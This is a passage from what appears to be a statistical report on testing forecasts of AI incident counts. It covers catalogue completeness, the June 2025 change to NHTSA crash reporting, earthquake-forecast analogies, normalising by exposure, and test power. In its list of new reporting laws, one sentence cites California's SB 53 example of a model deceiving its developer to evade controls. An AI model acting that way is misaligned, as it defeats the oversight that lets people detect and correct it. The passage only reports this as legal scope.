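- The total includes incidents without a label. For tests of the kinds of harm, the testers fix the classifier version in advance and run it once on the whole snapshot. They also need to measure its errors on a reasonably large sample. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot study used ten incidents, and even a classifier that got all ten right could plausibly be wrong about a quarter of the time.
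- The AIID's editors decide what is an incident, and nobody can appeal against their decisions for the purposes of the test. A named person with no stake in the forecast settles anything the rules do not cover, such as a damaged file or a change in the database's format, and publishes the reasons. Forecasters and testers declare any incidents they submit themselves, because a forecaster whose total is 20 short could otherwise go and look for 20 more.

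## What happens when reporting rules change

A frozen snapshot fixes which entries count, but the rules and habits that decide what enters the catalogue can still change. If a regulator raises a reporting threshold halfway through a test, or a database starts accepting a new kind of submission, a forecast can fail even though AI systems cause the amount of harm the forecaster expected.

Seismologists guard against the simplest version of this problem by counting only earthquakes above the magnitude of completeness, the level above which a catalogue contains every earthquake. Below that level, the count depends on how many seismometers are running and how close they are to the earthquakes. Werner and colleagues counted Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above, using a historical catalogue that appears complete from magnitude 4.5 upwards since 1901.

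Small changes in the magnitude threshold can change the count a lot. By the tenfold rule of the Gutenberg–Richter law, lowering the threshold by 0.1 raises the count by 26% (a factor of 10^0.1), and lowering it by 0.3 doubles the count. A correct forecast of 300 earthquakes would almost always fail if somebody lowered the threshold by 0.1, because about 378 would then count. The same mistake could go unnoticed when the numbers are small. Italy averaged 8.55 such earthquakes in five years, so a 26% increase would add only about two.

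### The wrong magnitude scale in Italy

Seismologists measure earthquakes on several scales. Local magnitude comes from the height of the waves on a seismograph, and moment magnitude from the area of the fault that moved and how far it slipped. The Italian organisers had decided to test forecasts with local magnitudes, but one of the catalogues they gave the modellers listed moment magnitudes. Werner and colleagues convert between them with the formula

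local magnitude = 1.231 × (moment magnitude − 1.145)

A moment magnitude of 4.95 is therefore a local magnitude of 4.68. Modellers had calibrated six of the twelve forecasts on moment magnitudes, so those forecasts included many earthquakes that were too small for the test. The excess is about 65% if the tenfold rule holds for moment magnitudes, and about 85% if it holds for local ones.

Only three earthquakes reached the threshold between 1988 and 1992, and all six forecasts failed the number test because they were too high. A forecast equal to the long-run average of 8.55 would just have passed, with a δ2 of 0.029. Raising that forecast by 65%, to 14.1, lowers δ2 to 0.0004. Werner and colleagues conclude that these failures reveal little except poor calibration. The hackathon team may have had a milder version of the same problem because it counted only labelled incidents.

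Werner and colleagues exposed the error by trying the forecasts on old data. By then the official test had begun, on 1 August 2009. The organisers opened a second round of submissions for 1 November and received 15 revised forecasts and two new ones.

In another Italian catalogue, which starts in 1981, the number of earthquakes recorded per year changed clearly in 1984, after repeated changes to the network of seismometers. Werner and colleagues therefore started their tests in 1985 and left out the first four of the catalogue's 22 years. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on the press and a small group of contributors instead of seismometers, and these sources can change without anybody recording the date.

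### What a change in reporting does to each test

Let λ be the expected number of harms and p the probability that a harm is reported. As with late entries, the expected count is pλ, and the entries follow a Poisson distribution if the harms do.

If a forecaster correctly expects 600 harms and half of them enter the catalogue, the forecast is 300 entries. The number test rejects this forecast if 335 or more entries appear. If the share of harms that enter the catalogue rises from 50% to 60%, the average count becomes 360, and the test rejects the forecast about 91% of the time, even though the forecaster was right about the number of harms.

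A wider distribution helps, but not enough. With an α of 0.007, the value that would have let the hackathon team's forecast for 2025 pass, a forecast of 300 passes with up to 362 entries but still fails about 46% of the time after the change. Extra variance is also suited to a reporting probability that rises one year and falls the next, whereas a new rule shifts every later year in the same direction.

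Larger counts make the problem worse. Even if the hackathon team's 2030 forecast of 1,902 incidents were correct, a rise in p from 0.50 to just over 0.52 would make it fail about half the time.

The results of the likelihood tests also depend on which kinds of harm the rule change affects. In this invented example, the 600 harms are 300 scams, 200 wrongful decisions and 100 crashes. The table gives the average number of entries after each change, and the test results use those averages.

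| Reporting probability | Scams | Wrongful decisions | Crashes | Number test | Likelihood test | Conditional likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all, as forecast | 150 | 100 | 50 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.6 for all | 180 | 120 | 60 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.7 for scams, 0.5 for the rest | 210 | 100 | 50 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 for scams, 0.4 for the rest | 180 | 80 | 40 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

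When p rises equally for every kind of harm, scams still make up half of the entries, so the forecast passes the conditional likelihood test. If only scams become easier to report, as in the third row, their share rises to 58% and the forecast fails, because a correct forecast would score that badly only about 0.7% of the time, below the 5% cut-off. A tester who didn't know about the change would conclude that the forecaster had misjudged the mix of harms.

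Reporting changes can also hide a bad forecast. If only 214 scams had occurred instead of 300, but the catalogue had recorded 70% of those 214, it would contain 150. The forecast would then pass all three tests, even though it had overestimated the number of scams by 40%.

A change in the reporting threshold mostly affects minor incidents, so it also distorts a severity test. Suppose a forecast of 240 minor and 60 severe incidents is exactly right, but a new rule excludes half of the minor ones from the count. The severe share rises from 20% to 33%, and the forecast fails the severity test even though its number of severe incidents was correct.

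### The June 2025 change to American crash reports

The clearest real example is from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since June 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original rules that August, and a second amended version (NHTSA, 2023) took effect on 15 May 2023. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) made the largest change and took effect on 16 June 2025.

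Until then, companies had to report an automated-driving crash if it caused any property damage, according to Waymo (2025), which operates most of the driverless taxis in the data. The order now sets a $1,000 threshold for crashes that only damage property. Below that threshold, companies must still report a crash if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object, but not if another vehicle hit theirs. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the regulator wanted to filter out many of the cases in which the automated vehicle was standing still.

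The probability that a crash is reported therefore fell for some kinds of crash but not others. Waymo calls the new requirement asymmetric. It has stopped comparing its total crash rate with that of human drivers, because no data on human drivers are collected under the same rule.

The amendment also reduced the number of reports per crash. Under the earlier versions, several companies often had to report the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found 977 separate incidents among 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Now one company's report is usually enough, so anyone who had forecast the number of records would see a drop unrelated to road safety.

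Companies no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance, which needs an attentive human driver, just because a vehicle needed a tow. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new rules dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport crashes.

None of this visibly reduced the yearly count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives NHTSA's figures for automated driving as 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. After removing duplicates and cases outside its scope, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 828 incidents up to the end of 2024, about 20 a month, and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, about 81 a month and mostly under the stricter rule. Automated vehicles were driving many more miles, which masked any reduction from the new threshold.

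NHTSA now expects about 5,425 reportable automated-driving crashes a year. Of these, 2,810 are serious enough to require a report within five days. Companies report the other 2,615 monthly, so nearly half of the expected count depends on the rules for property damage. If another amendment removed just 6% of the monthly reports, a Poisson forecast of 5,425 that was correct before the change would fail more often than not.

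Another change is quite possible. The reporting duty lasts for three years from 24 April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so anyone who forecasts crash reports for 2028 has to guess which rules will apply. However, in May 2026 NHTSA kept the rule that companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, partly because changing the rule could make trends harder to compare.

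Reporting can also change without a new rule. On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that carmakers whose vehicles transmit crash data may report more driver-assistance crashes than those that rely on customers to tell them. If a large carmaker's cars began transmitting this data, the count would probably rise.

### New legal duties and changes at the databases

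Several new laws require companies to report AI incidents, but with much higher thresholds than the AIID's:

- The EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the harm. Near misses do not count. The Act's original timetable started this duty for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for such systems, so forecasters should not rely on the original date.
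- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some incidents count before anybody is hurt, such as a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.
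- New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027 and uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Anyone who had forecast the number of reports from that version would have needed to start again before the law took effect.

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so outsiders cannot use the reports as a catalogue. The laws could still affect the AIID indirectly if journalists learn of incidents that companies would otherwise have kept private. About 50 additional entries would be enough to make a correct Poisson forecast of 628 incidents for 2027 fail roughly half the time.

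The databases' methods also change. Sidhu and colleagues trace the AIID's definition of an incident back to a version that covered cases where AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The current wording, read literally, includes more cases because an allegation of harm is enough, but the editors may have accepted allegations all along.

The OECD monitor's figures are harder to reconcile. Cebrian and colleagues found about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. Yet Stanford HAI describes January 2026 as a record month, with 435 incidents, not counting hazards. If both figures came from the same method, more than 400 of the 844 entries must have been hazards. That is possible, but a change in how the software groups or classifies news stories could also explain the difference. A forecaster would need to know which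 explanation is right before using the older series to predict the newer one.

### Testing only the serious cases

When a catalogue's coverage changes, seismologists test forecasts only on earthquakes above a magnitude that it has always covered fully. Waymo expects the same approach to work for crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, because it believes companies must report them under both the old and the new rules.

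That is right for airbags but doubtful for minor injuries. Suppose another car bumps an automated taxi from behind and a passenger complains of neck pain but does not go to hospital. If the damage is under $1,000, the new order doesn't seem to require a report. A threshold based on deaths, trips to hospital and airbag deployments would be safer.

Tow-aways would be a poor measure of crash severity. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159, even though the automated vehicle was disproportionately the one standing still. Jang attributes this to companies collecting any vehicle that cannot resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

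Subtracting Jang's figures for 2021 to 2024 from the totals gives the counts for later incidents. The change in the share of severe incidents depends heavily on the definition of "severe". Incidents with an evident injury or an airbag deployment made up 12% of the total up to 2024 and 13% afterwards. If crashes with any tow also count as severe, the share rises from 29% to 50%. A forecaster who used the second definition might think that crashes had become much more serious.

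A high threshold also leaves fewer events to test. Only 103 of Jang's 828 incidents up to 2024 involved an evident injury or an airbag. The Poisson number test allows an error of about 7% either way for a forecast of 828 incidents, and about 19% for a forecast of 103.

A safe threshold for AI incidents in general is hard to find. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of injury crashes in the United States in 2019 never reached the police, so even physical injuries can go unrecorded. Officials record nearly every death, but they may not know that the person had been talking to a chatbot.

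### Classifying old incidents under new rules

Testers can also measure the effect of a rule change by applying both rules to the same incidents. Suppose they take 200 crashes from before June 2025 and find that 150 would still require a report under the new order. They could then multiply a forecast made for the old rules by 0.75, so a forecast of 300 reported crashes would become 225.

Estimating the 75% from a sample adds some uncertainty. With 200 crashes, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, or 9 crashes on the original forecast of 300. The Poisson standard deviation for a forecast of 225 is 15, and combining the two gives about 17.6, so the limits should be slightly wider.

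This works only when the new rule is stricter. If the reporting threshold falls, the old catalogue lacks the minor incidents that would now count, and reviewing its entries cannot recover them. The testers then need a period in which the database includes every incident that meets the new rule and marks those that would also have met the old one.

Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of the 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A judgment stood if at least two of the three authors agreed, and all three discussed the remaining cases. After excluding cases such as crashes on private property, they classified 22% of the remaining 736 as reportable or possibly reportable. They consider the method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

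A language model is faster but may apply the rule differently. Jang gave a model a written version of the same standard, and it chose 26.8% of comparable incidents, where Teoh and colleagues had chosen 21.6%. The model's share is about a quarter higher, which is a larger relative change than the one from 0.5 to 0.6 that made a correct forecast fail nine times in ten. When Jang added or changed details that the model had been told to ignore, its answer changed in about 18% of cases. The same people or the same model should therefore classify the sample under both rules, so that at least some of their errors cancel out.

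### Estimating the reporting probability from two catalogues

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many incidents a catalogue misses. If catalogue B holds 200 incidents and 120 of them are also in catalogue A, A's reporting probability is about 120/200, or 0.6. If A holds 300 incidents, the estimated total is 300/0.6, or 500.

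The method assumes that being in one catalogue does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor violate this assumption because both rely on news coverage. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, of which 200 are newsworthy and 800 are obscure, and each catalogue independently records 80% of the newsworthy ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each then holds 240 incidents, so the true reporting probability is 24%. But they share 136 incidents, so the method gives an estimate of 136/240, or 57%.

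The proportional error in the estimate varies, so the estimate can't reliably measure the change in p, which is all a test needs. If catalogue A starts recording 20% of the obscure harms, its true reporting probability rises by a third, from 24% to 32%, but the estimate rises only from 57% to 60%. Testers would miss most of the change.

A catalogue of incidents that must be reported by law would be better to compare with the AIID than another catalogue based on news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. People testing forecasts could check each year what share of the officially reported collisions also appears in the AIID.

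The AIID has probably recorded only a small share of the incidents in the federal data. Teoh and colleagues found 977 incidents in that data for three and a half years alone. Even if all 75 AIID incidents had come from those years and each matched one of the 977, the AIID would have recorded less than 8%. Most of the others were probably too minor to interest a journalist. The comparison would also be of little use for estimating what share of scams or deepfakes the AIID records, because no similar legal catalogue exists for them.

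### Forecasts that depend on the rules

Forecasters could avoid some of these corrections by saying in advance what they expect under different rules. Someone forecasting automated-driving crashes for 2028 could give separate expected counts for the five-day and monthly reports. If NHTSA abolished the monthly reports, the testers would use only the five-day count.

If a rule changes partway through the year, forecasters can weight the forecast under each rule by the share of the year it applied. Suppose a forecaster expected 1,000 crashes in 2025 under the old rules and 800 under the new ones, spread evenly over the year in both cases. The old rules applied for 166 of the 365 days, so the combined forecast would be 1,000 × 166/365 + 800 × 199/365, or about 891.

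This only works for changes that forecasters can foresee. When an unforeseen change happens, the testers can stop the test that day, score the forecast up to that point and invite new forecasts for the following period, much as the Italian organisers did after the magnitude error. Stopping early weakens the test. If a forecast of 300 incidents for the year were tested only up to 15 June, the test would cover about 136 of them, and the forecast could be off by up to 17%, instead of 11%, and still pass.

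For the AIID's 2027 count, a reasonable rule would be to stop the test if the database changes its definition of an incident or starts importing entries automatically from another source. New reporting laws would not stop the test, because forecasters can read them beforehand and allow for their effects. The testers would have to publish these conditions before January. Otherwise, a forecaster who was doing badly could cite almost any change at the database as a reason to start again.

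## What reported counts say about actual AI failures

The number of reported incidents can also rise simply because people use AI systems more. The expected count is the product of three factors:

expected count = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures can occur, such as miles driven or questions answered. In these invented examples the three factors vary widely, but the expected count is always 300:

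| Uses (millions) | Failures per million uses | Actual failures | Reporting probability | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 750 | 40% | 300 |

The number test uses only the expected count, so it cannot distinguish these cases. A forecaster who expected the first row would probably pass if the third occurred, even though they predicted only half the failures.

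The reporting probability comes from multiplying the probabilities of passing each step between a harm and a database entry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six steps. If 80% of harms got through each step, 26% would reach the database. If 85% got through each step, 38% would reach it, and the count would be 44% higher for the same number of harms.

Safety work may be falling further behind deployment, but the rise in the AIID's yearly total from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025 doesn't establish that. The total would have risen about as much if use had grown sixfold and failures per use had fallen by 60%. People still often take a rising count as evidence about safety. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), for example, cites the AIID increase under the heading of accelerating harm and infers that safety work is falling further behind.

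Estimates for one kind of harm show how far the factors can diverge. The monitoring framework estimates how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot responded harmfully. Combining those estimates with the matching AIID entries gives this new breakdown:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
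| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| AIID entries per million harmful conversations | 0.83 | 3 | × 3.6 |
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The entries increased sixfold while the average conversation became less dangerous. The estimates are rough. The researchers took the harmful share from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations and applied it to all such conversations and to other companies' chatbots, so 60% is probably too high. But even if the harmful share had not fallen, greater use would explain only half of the sixfold rise.

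### Comparing the AIID with California's collision reports

Self-driving cars provide the best available check on AIID counts. Companies that test them in California must report both their collisions and their total autonomous mileage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, published in April 2026, Sophia Abraham, Taiye Chen and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

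The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and California recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. News coverage might lag behind the collisions, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

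They also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting κ (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance) is 0.062, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These results are weak evidence that the AIID tracks collisions, but they are not quite as bad as they look. Even a fair random sample of collisions would correlate poorly with the full record if the sample were small. Suppose California had an average of 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID recorded each with an 8% chance. The expected correlation would be only about 0.42. The observed 0.123 is well below that, and with 74 months of data its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.34. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but there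 are only 74 between its dates.)

The κ is low partly because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months. Those months fell into a phase that the Californian series never entered, so the two series could not agree in them. In the remaining 39 months, they agreed 13 times by the paper's count, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The two catalogues also differ in scope. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and incidents that were not collisions, such as a 2021 allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from scope rather than from how well journalists cover crashes.

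The clearest divergence came after a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of autonomous-vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to media coverage. It was not statistically significant, but the AIID counts alone would not have revealed that a major operator had stopped driving.

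The researchers could calculate a rate per mile only for December 2020 to November 2024, when they had mileage data. In that time, the AIID recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, while the raw count stayed roughly flat. This fits the researchers' view that the incidents resulted from growing use rather than growing danger.

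The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). That p-value implies that the change over the whole period could have been anything from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles to a rise of about 0.9. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in only one. The study shows that the AIID's count is a poor indicator of collisions, but for these reasons it cannot establish whether self-driving cars became safer.

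### Forecasting a rate

A forecaster who predicts failures per unit of exposure doesn't have to predict how much people will use a technology. At the end of the period, the testers multiply the forecast rate by the measured exposure and use the result as the expected count in the ordinary number test. If the forecast has several bins, each can have its own rate and exposure. With a single overall rate, a company that moved its cars from city streets to quieter roads might seem to have made them safer.

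NHTSA's count of automated-driving crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles by the monitoring framework's estimate. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

Suppose somebody had forecast at the end of 2024 that mileage would double and the crash rate would stay the same. The expected count for 2025 would have been 1,074, and the actual count of 1,021 would have been close enough for the forecast to pass, with a δ2 of about 0.05. Both assumptions were wrong, but the errors almost cancelled out because mileage more than tripled while the rate fell by 42%.

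The rate test would have exposed the mistake. At 9.4 crashes per million miles, 187 million miles would produce about 1,760 reports, far more than the 1,021 that companies filed. Conversely, a forecaster who expected 5.5 crashes per million miles but only 100 million miles would forecast 550 reports and fail the ordinary test, but pass the rate test.

The result is no more reliable than the mileage figure, which here is an estimate. The industry association's totals stop in May 2025, so the framework scaled up Waymo's mileage using two estimates of the company's share of the total, 49% and 68%, and averaged the results. Using 49% alone would give about 234 million miles for 2025 and a rate of 4.4 crashes per million miles. Using 68% alone would give about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5.

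The researchers allow for an error of a factor of 1.5 either way in the mileage. The constant-rate forecast would then pass with between about 1,170 and 2,650 reports, but the actual count is outside that range, so the forecast still fails. The forecaster could object that the 9.4 came from an equally uncertain mileage figure for 2024. Allowing for that error too raises δ2 to about 0.03, and the forecast narrowly passes.

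Testers should therefore commit to a source for the exposure figure in advance, as they do with the catalogue. Better data would help even more. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wants developers of automated driving systems to state how and where they will publish crash and exposure data. NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects, and says the order is not currently designed to support normalised figures.

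### What exposure cannot correct

Dividing by exposure leaves the other two factors multiplied together. A forecast of crashes per million miles is therefore a forecast of *reported* crashes, and the NHTSA figures for 2025 partly reflect the narrower reporting rule that took effect in June. To account for the whole fall in the rate, that rule would have had to exclude well over half of the later crashes, so it probably explains only part of the fall.

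When a catalogue depends on the press, the probability that an incident is reported may drift for years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two opposing biases in the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, a fall in reported incidents per use could result from journalists losing interest rather than from AI failing less often.

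*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became less frequent. A count based on press stories could have missed much of that improvement.

Reported counts can also be misleading when used to compare companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, warns that databases based on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small firm could have fewer reported incidents per user than a famous one even if its product is more dangerous.

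Companies also miss some of their own failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Which uses of AI have a measure of exposure

Self-driving cars are unusual because miles are easy to define and companies already record them. For most other uses, researchers have only a stand-in or nothing at all:

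| Use or harm | Best available measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Miles driven autonomously | National totals are partly estimates |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Conversations estimated from OpenAI's figures | Assumes that users of other chatbots behave the same way |
| Deepfakes | GitHub stars for deepfake software | Stars do not measure use |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | Share of cities whose police use it | The latest survey data are from 2020, and nobody counts state and local searches |
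| Deepfake investment scams | Number of adults online | Does not show how many scams reach them |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms | Number of such firms | Does not show how often attackers target them |

The monitoring framework leaves open whether harm per exposure is rising or falling in the last three cases. Scams and cyberattacks are particularly difficult to assess because attackers do not publish how many attempts they make, and failed attempts often go unreported.

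Abraham and colleagues needed some measure for deepfakes, so they used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months, because tools become obsolete.

A star doesn't show whether someone used the software once, a thousand times or never. The index also depends heavily on how quickly older stars lose weight. If a project gained 10,000 stars and then no more, the index would count 2,500 of them after four years with a half-life of two years, but only 39 with a half-life of six months. The researchers found a lasting rise in deepfake incidents relative to the index whichever half-life they used, but the estimated start of that rise varied between September 2021 and February 2022.

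A forecast of incidents per star would be harder to interpret. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in any period the researchers identified. After they adjusted for stars and media attention, the rate was close to the historical average because the star index had also grown. The researchers leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had grown faster than the incidents. A test based on stars would still give a clear pass or fail, but the result would not show how safe deepfake tools were.

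### What experts can infer from incident reports

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know how companies deploy a technology can draw sound conclusions from incident reports, even when a statistical model does not yield any. They tried this with the AIID's self-driving incidents, leaving out California's collision records.

They first removed Tesla incidents, because a human driver supervises those cars, and focused on California. They then assumed that companies would not make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. They identified three events in the reports, which were Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after the 2023 accident. The two Cruise events matched important changes in the Californian data.

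This is a fair argument for reading the reports as well as counting them. Someone who read about the Cruise accident would have known to expect fewer miles, but could not have learned this from the monthly count. However, the researchers already knew the industry's history and had the Californian data for comparison, so the exercise was not a prospective test. Their assumption about safety also presupposes the answer that a forecast of failures per mile is supposed to provide. They acknowledge that their reasoning identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

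### When the count itself is useful

For some purposes, we don't need to separate the three factors. Whoever processes the reports needs to know how many will arrive, whatever the cause. NHTSA (2021) first estimated that its crash-reporting order would take companies 12,539 hours a year, then raised the figure to 31,319, partly after seeing five months of actual reports. Its latest estimate is 19,208 hours. An accurate forecast of the number of reports would have improved the first estimate, even if the forecast had misjudged the individual factors.

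AIID editors could plan their work the same way, but they would need a forecast of all new entries, including late ones, rather than of one year's incidents.

Software security already has forecasts of this kind. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicts how many software vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, will be added to the public catalogue. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives a median forecast of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST describes the forecast as a planning tool for security teams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*.

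*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that the catalogue had grown by 20,293 entries by the end of April, 46% more than expected from a yearly forecast of 43,757. Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their cataloguing, and says that software did not suddenly become less secure. The 43,757 forecast is well below the median that SecureWorld reports. Gamblin's revised projection of 65,632 is only 10% above that median and well inside the interval.

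People who maintain the catalogue have to handle all the extra entries, but a security team mainly needs to know which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. Gamblin expects only 69 of the 10,800 entries that the two organisations will add between May and December to describe such flaws.

Many people who work on AI risk are in the security team's position. In the monitoring framework's survey of 44 professionals, 40 gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to the need for better methods of estimating how different types of incident are changing. A forecast of the total count would not show how each type is changing.

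A forecast has to be reasonably precise even to be useful for planning. Abraham and colleagues used three models to project deepfake incidents for the 12 months after September 2025 and got 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month. An editor who took all three seriously would have to prepare for 31 to 197 incidents over the year.

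## How long a test must run and how to set it up

A forecast may pass the number test because it is accurate or because too few events occurred to expose its error. The power of a test is the chance that it rejects a forecast with an error of a given size, and statisticians usually aim for 80%. Testers can calculate the power before the test begins and, if it is too low, lengthen the test, widen its scope or ask a different question. The calculations below for AI forecasts are new.

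### The smallest error a test can detect

For a Poisson forecast with an expected count of λ, tested at the 5% level, the smallest error that the number test detects with 80% power is roughly

2.8 / √λ

as a fraction of the forecast. The typical Poisson deviation is 1/√λ of the forecast. If the true average is 1.96 of these deviations away, it lies at the edge of the passing range and the forecast fails about half the time. Another 0.84 makes it fail four times in five.

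The detectable error is about 89% for 10 expected events, 28% for 100 and 16% for 300. Halving the error takes four times as many events. This rule is only approximate for small counts. A forecast of 10 events fails if 18 or more occur, or 3 or fewer. Under the exact Poisson probabilities, the test has at least an 80% chance of rejecting that forecast only if the true average is at least about 21.5 or at most about 2.3.

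Overdispersion makes errors harder to detect. With the negative binomial parameter α, the rule becomes 2.8 × √(1/λ + α):

| Expected count | Poisson | α = 0.007 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 92% | 97% |
| 100 | 28% | 37% | 48% |
| 300 | 16% | 28% | 43% |
| 628 (hackathon team's forecast for 2027) | 11% | 26% | 41% |
| 1,902 (hackathon team's forecast for 2030) | 6% | 24% | 40% |

In the last column, the detectable error hardly shrinks when the count rises from 300 incidents to 1,902. If journalists lose interest in AI for a year, that affects all the year's incidents, however many there are. If the rate varies independently from one year to the next, testing over k years with similar counts shrinks the detectable error by a factor of √k, so three years would reduce the 26% for 2027 to 15%.

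For 2025, the recorded total of 362 was 20% above the forecast of 302. If 362 was also the true average, a Poisson test would detect the error about 90% of the time. A test with an α of 0.007 would detect it slightly less than half the time.

### Events too rare to test

If no events occur, the number test rejects a forecast only if its expected count is above about 3.7, since e^(−3.7) is about 2.5%. A forecast of one AI catastrophe every 20 years would fail only after 74 years without one. A single catastrophe in the first year would not fail it either, because the forecast gave a 4.9% chance of at least one, which is above the 2.5% cutoff. Any expected count from 0.026 to 3.6 passes with either no event or one, so two forecasts could differ by a factor of more than 100 and both pass.

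Comparing two such forecasts directly doesn't help much. Suppose one forecaster expects 0.05 catastrophes a year and another expects 0.005. Ten years without a catastrophe are only 1.6 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.45, and in a standard guide reproduced by Taroni and colleagues, anything below 1.1 is "hardly worth mentioning". The logarithm would reach 3, the guide's threshold for strong evidence, only after 67 years without a catastrophe.

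Forecasts of rare catastrophes therefore stay untested in practice. Testers can check whether the same forecaster does well on more common events, such as near misses. But success on those events is good evidence about catastrophe forecasts only if near misses and catastrophes have similar causes, and AI has no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter law to connect minor events with severe ones.

### Waiting longer or counting more

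The Italian earthquake experiment recorded only nine target earthquakes in its first four years or so. Taroni and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to test a larger region so that enough earthquakes occur sooner. The seismologist David Jackson calls this "trading space for time". Seismologists can also wait, because the average rate of earthquakes in a region changes little over a few decades.

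Running a test for longer helps less with AI than with earthquakes because the systems, their uses and the reporting all change during the test. A five-year test that began in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, would end in December 2026. A failure would show that the forecaster had not foreseen chatbots, which would already be clear before the test ended.

Growth also gives the later years most of the weight. If incidents increase by 45% a year, the last year of a five-year test contains 37% of the incidents and the first year only 8%. Errors in different years can cancel out too. The hackathon team's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to 1,066. If the counts were 350 and 716, the combined forecast would be correct even though both yearly forecasts were badly wrong.

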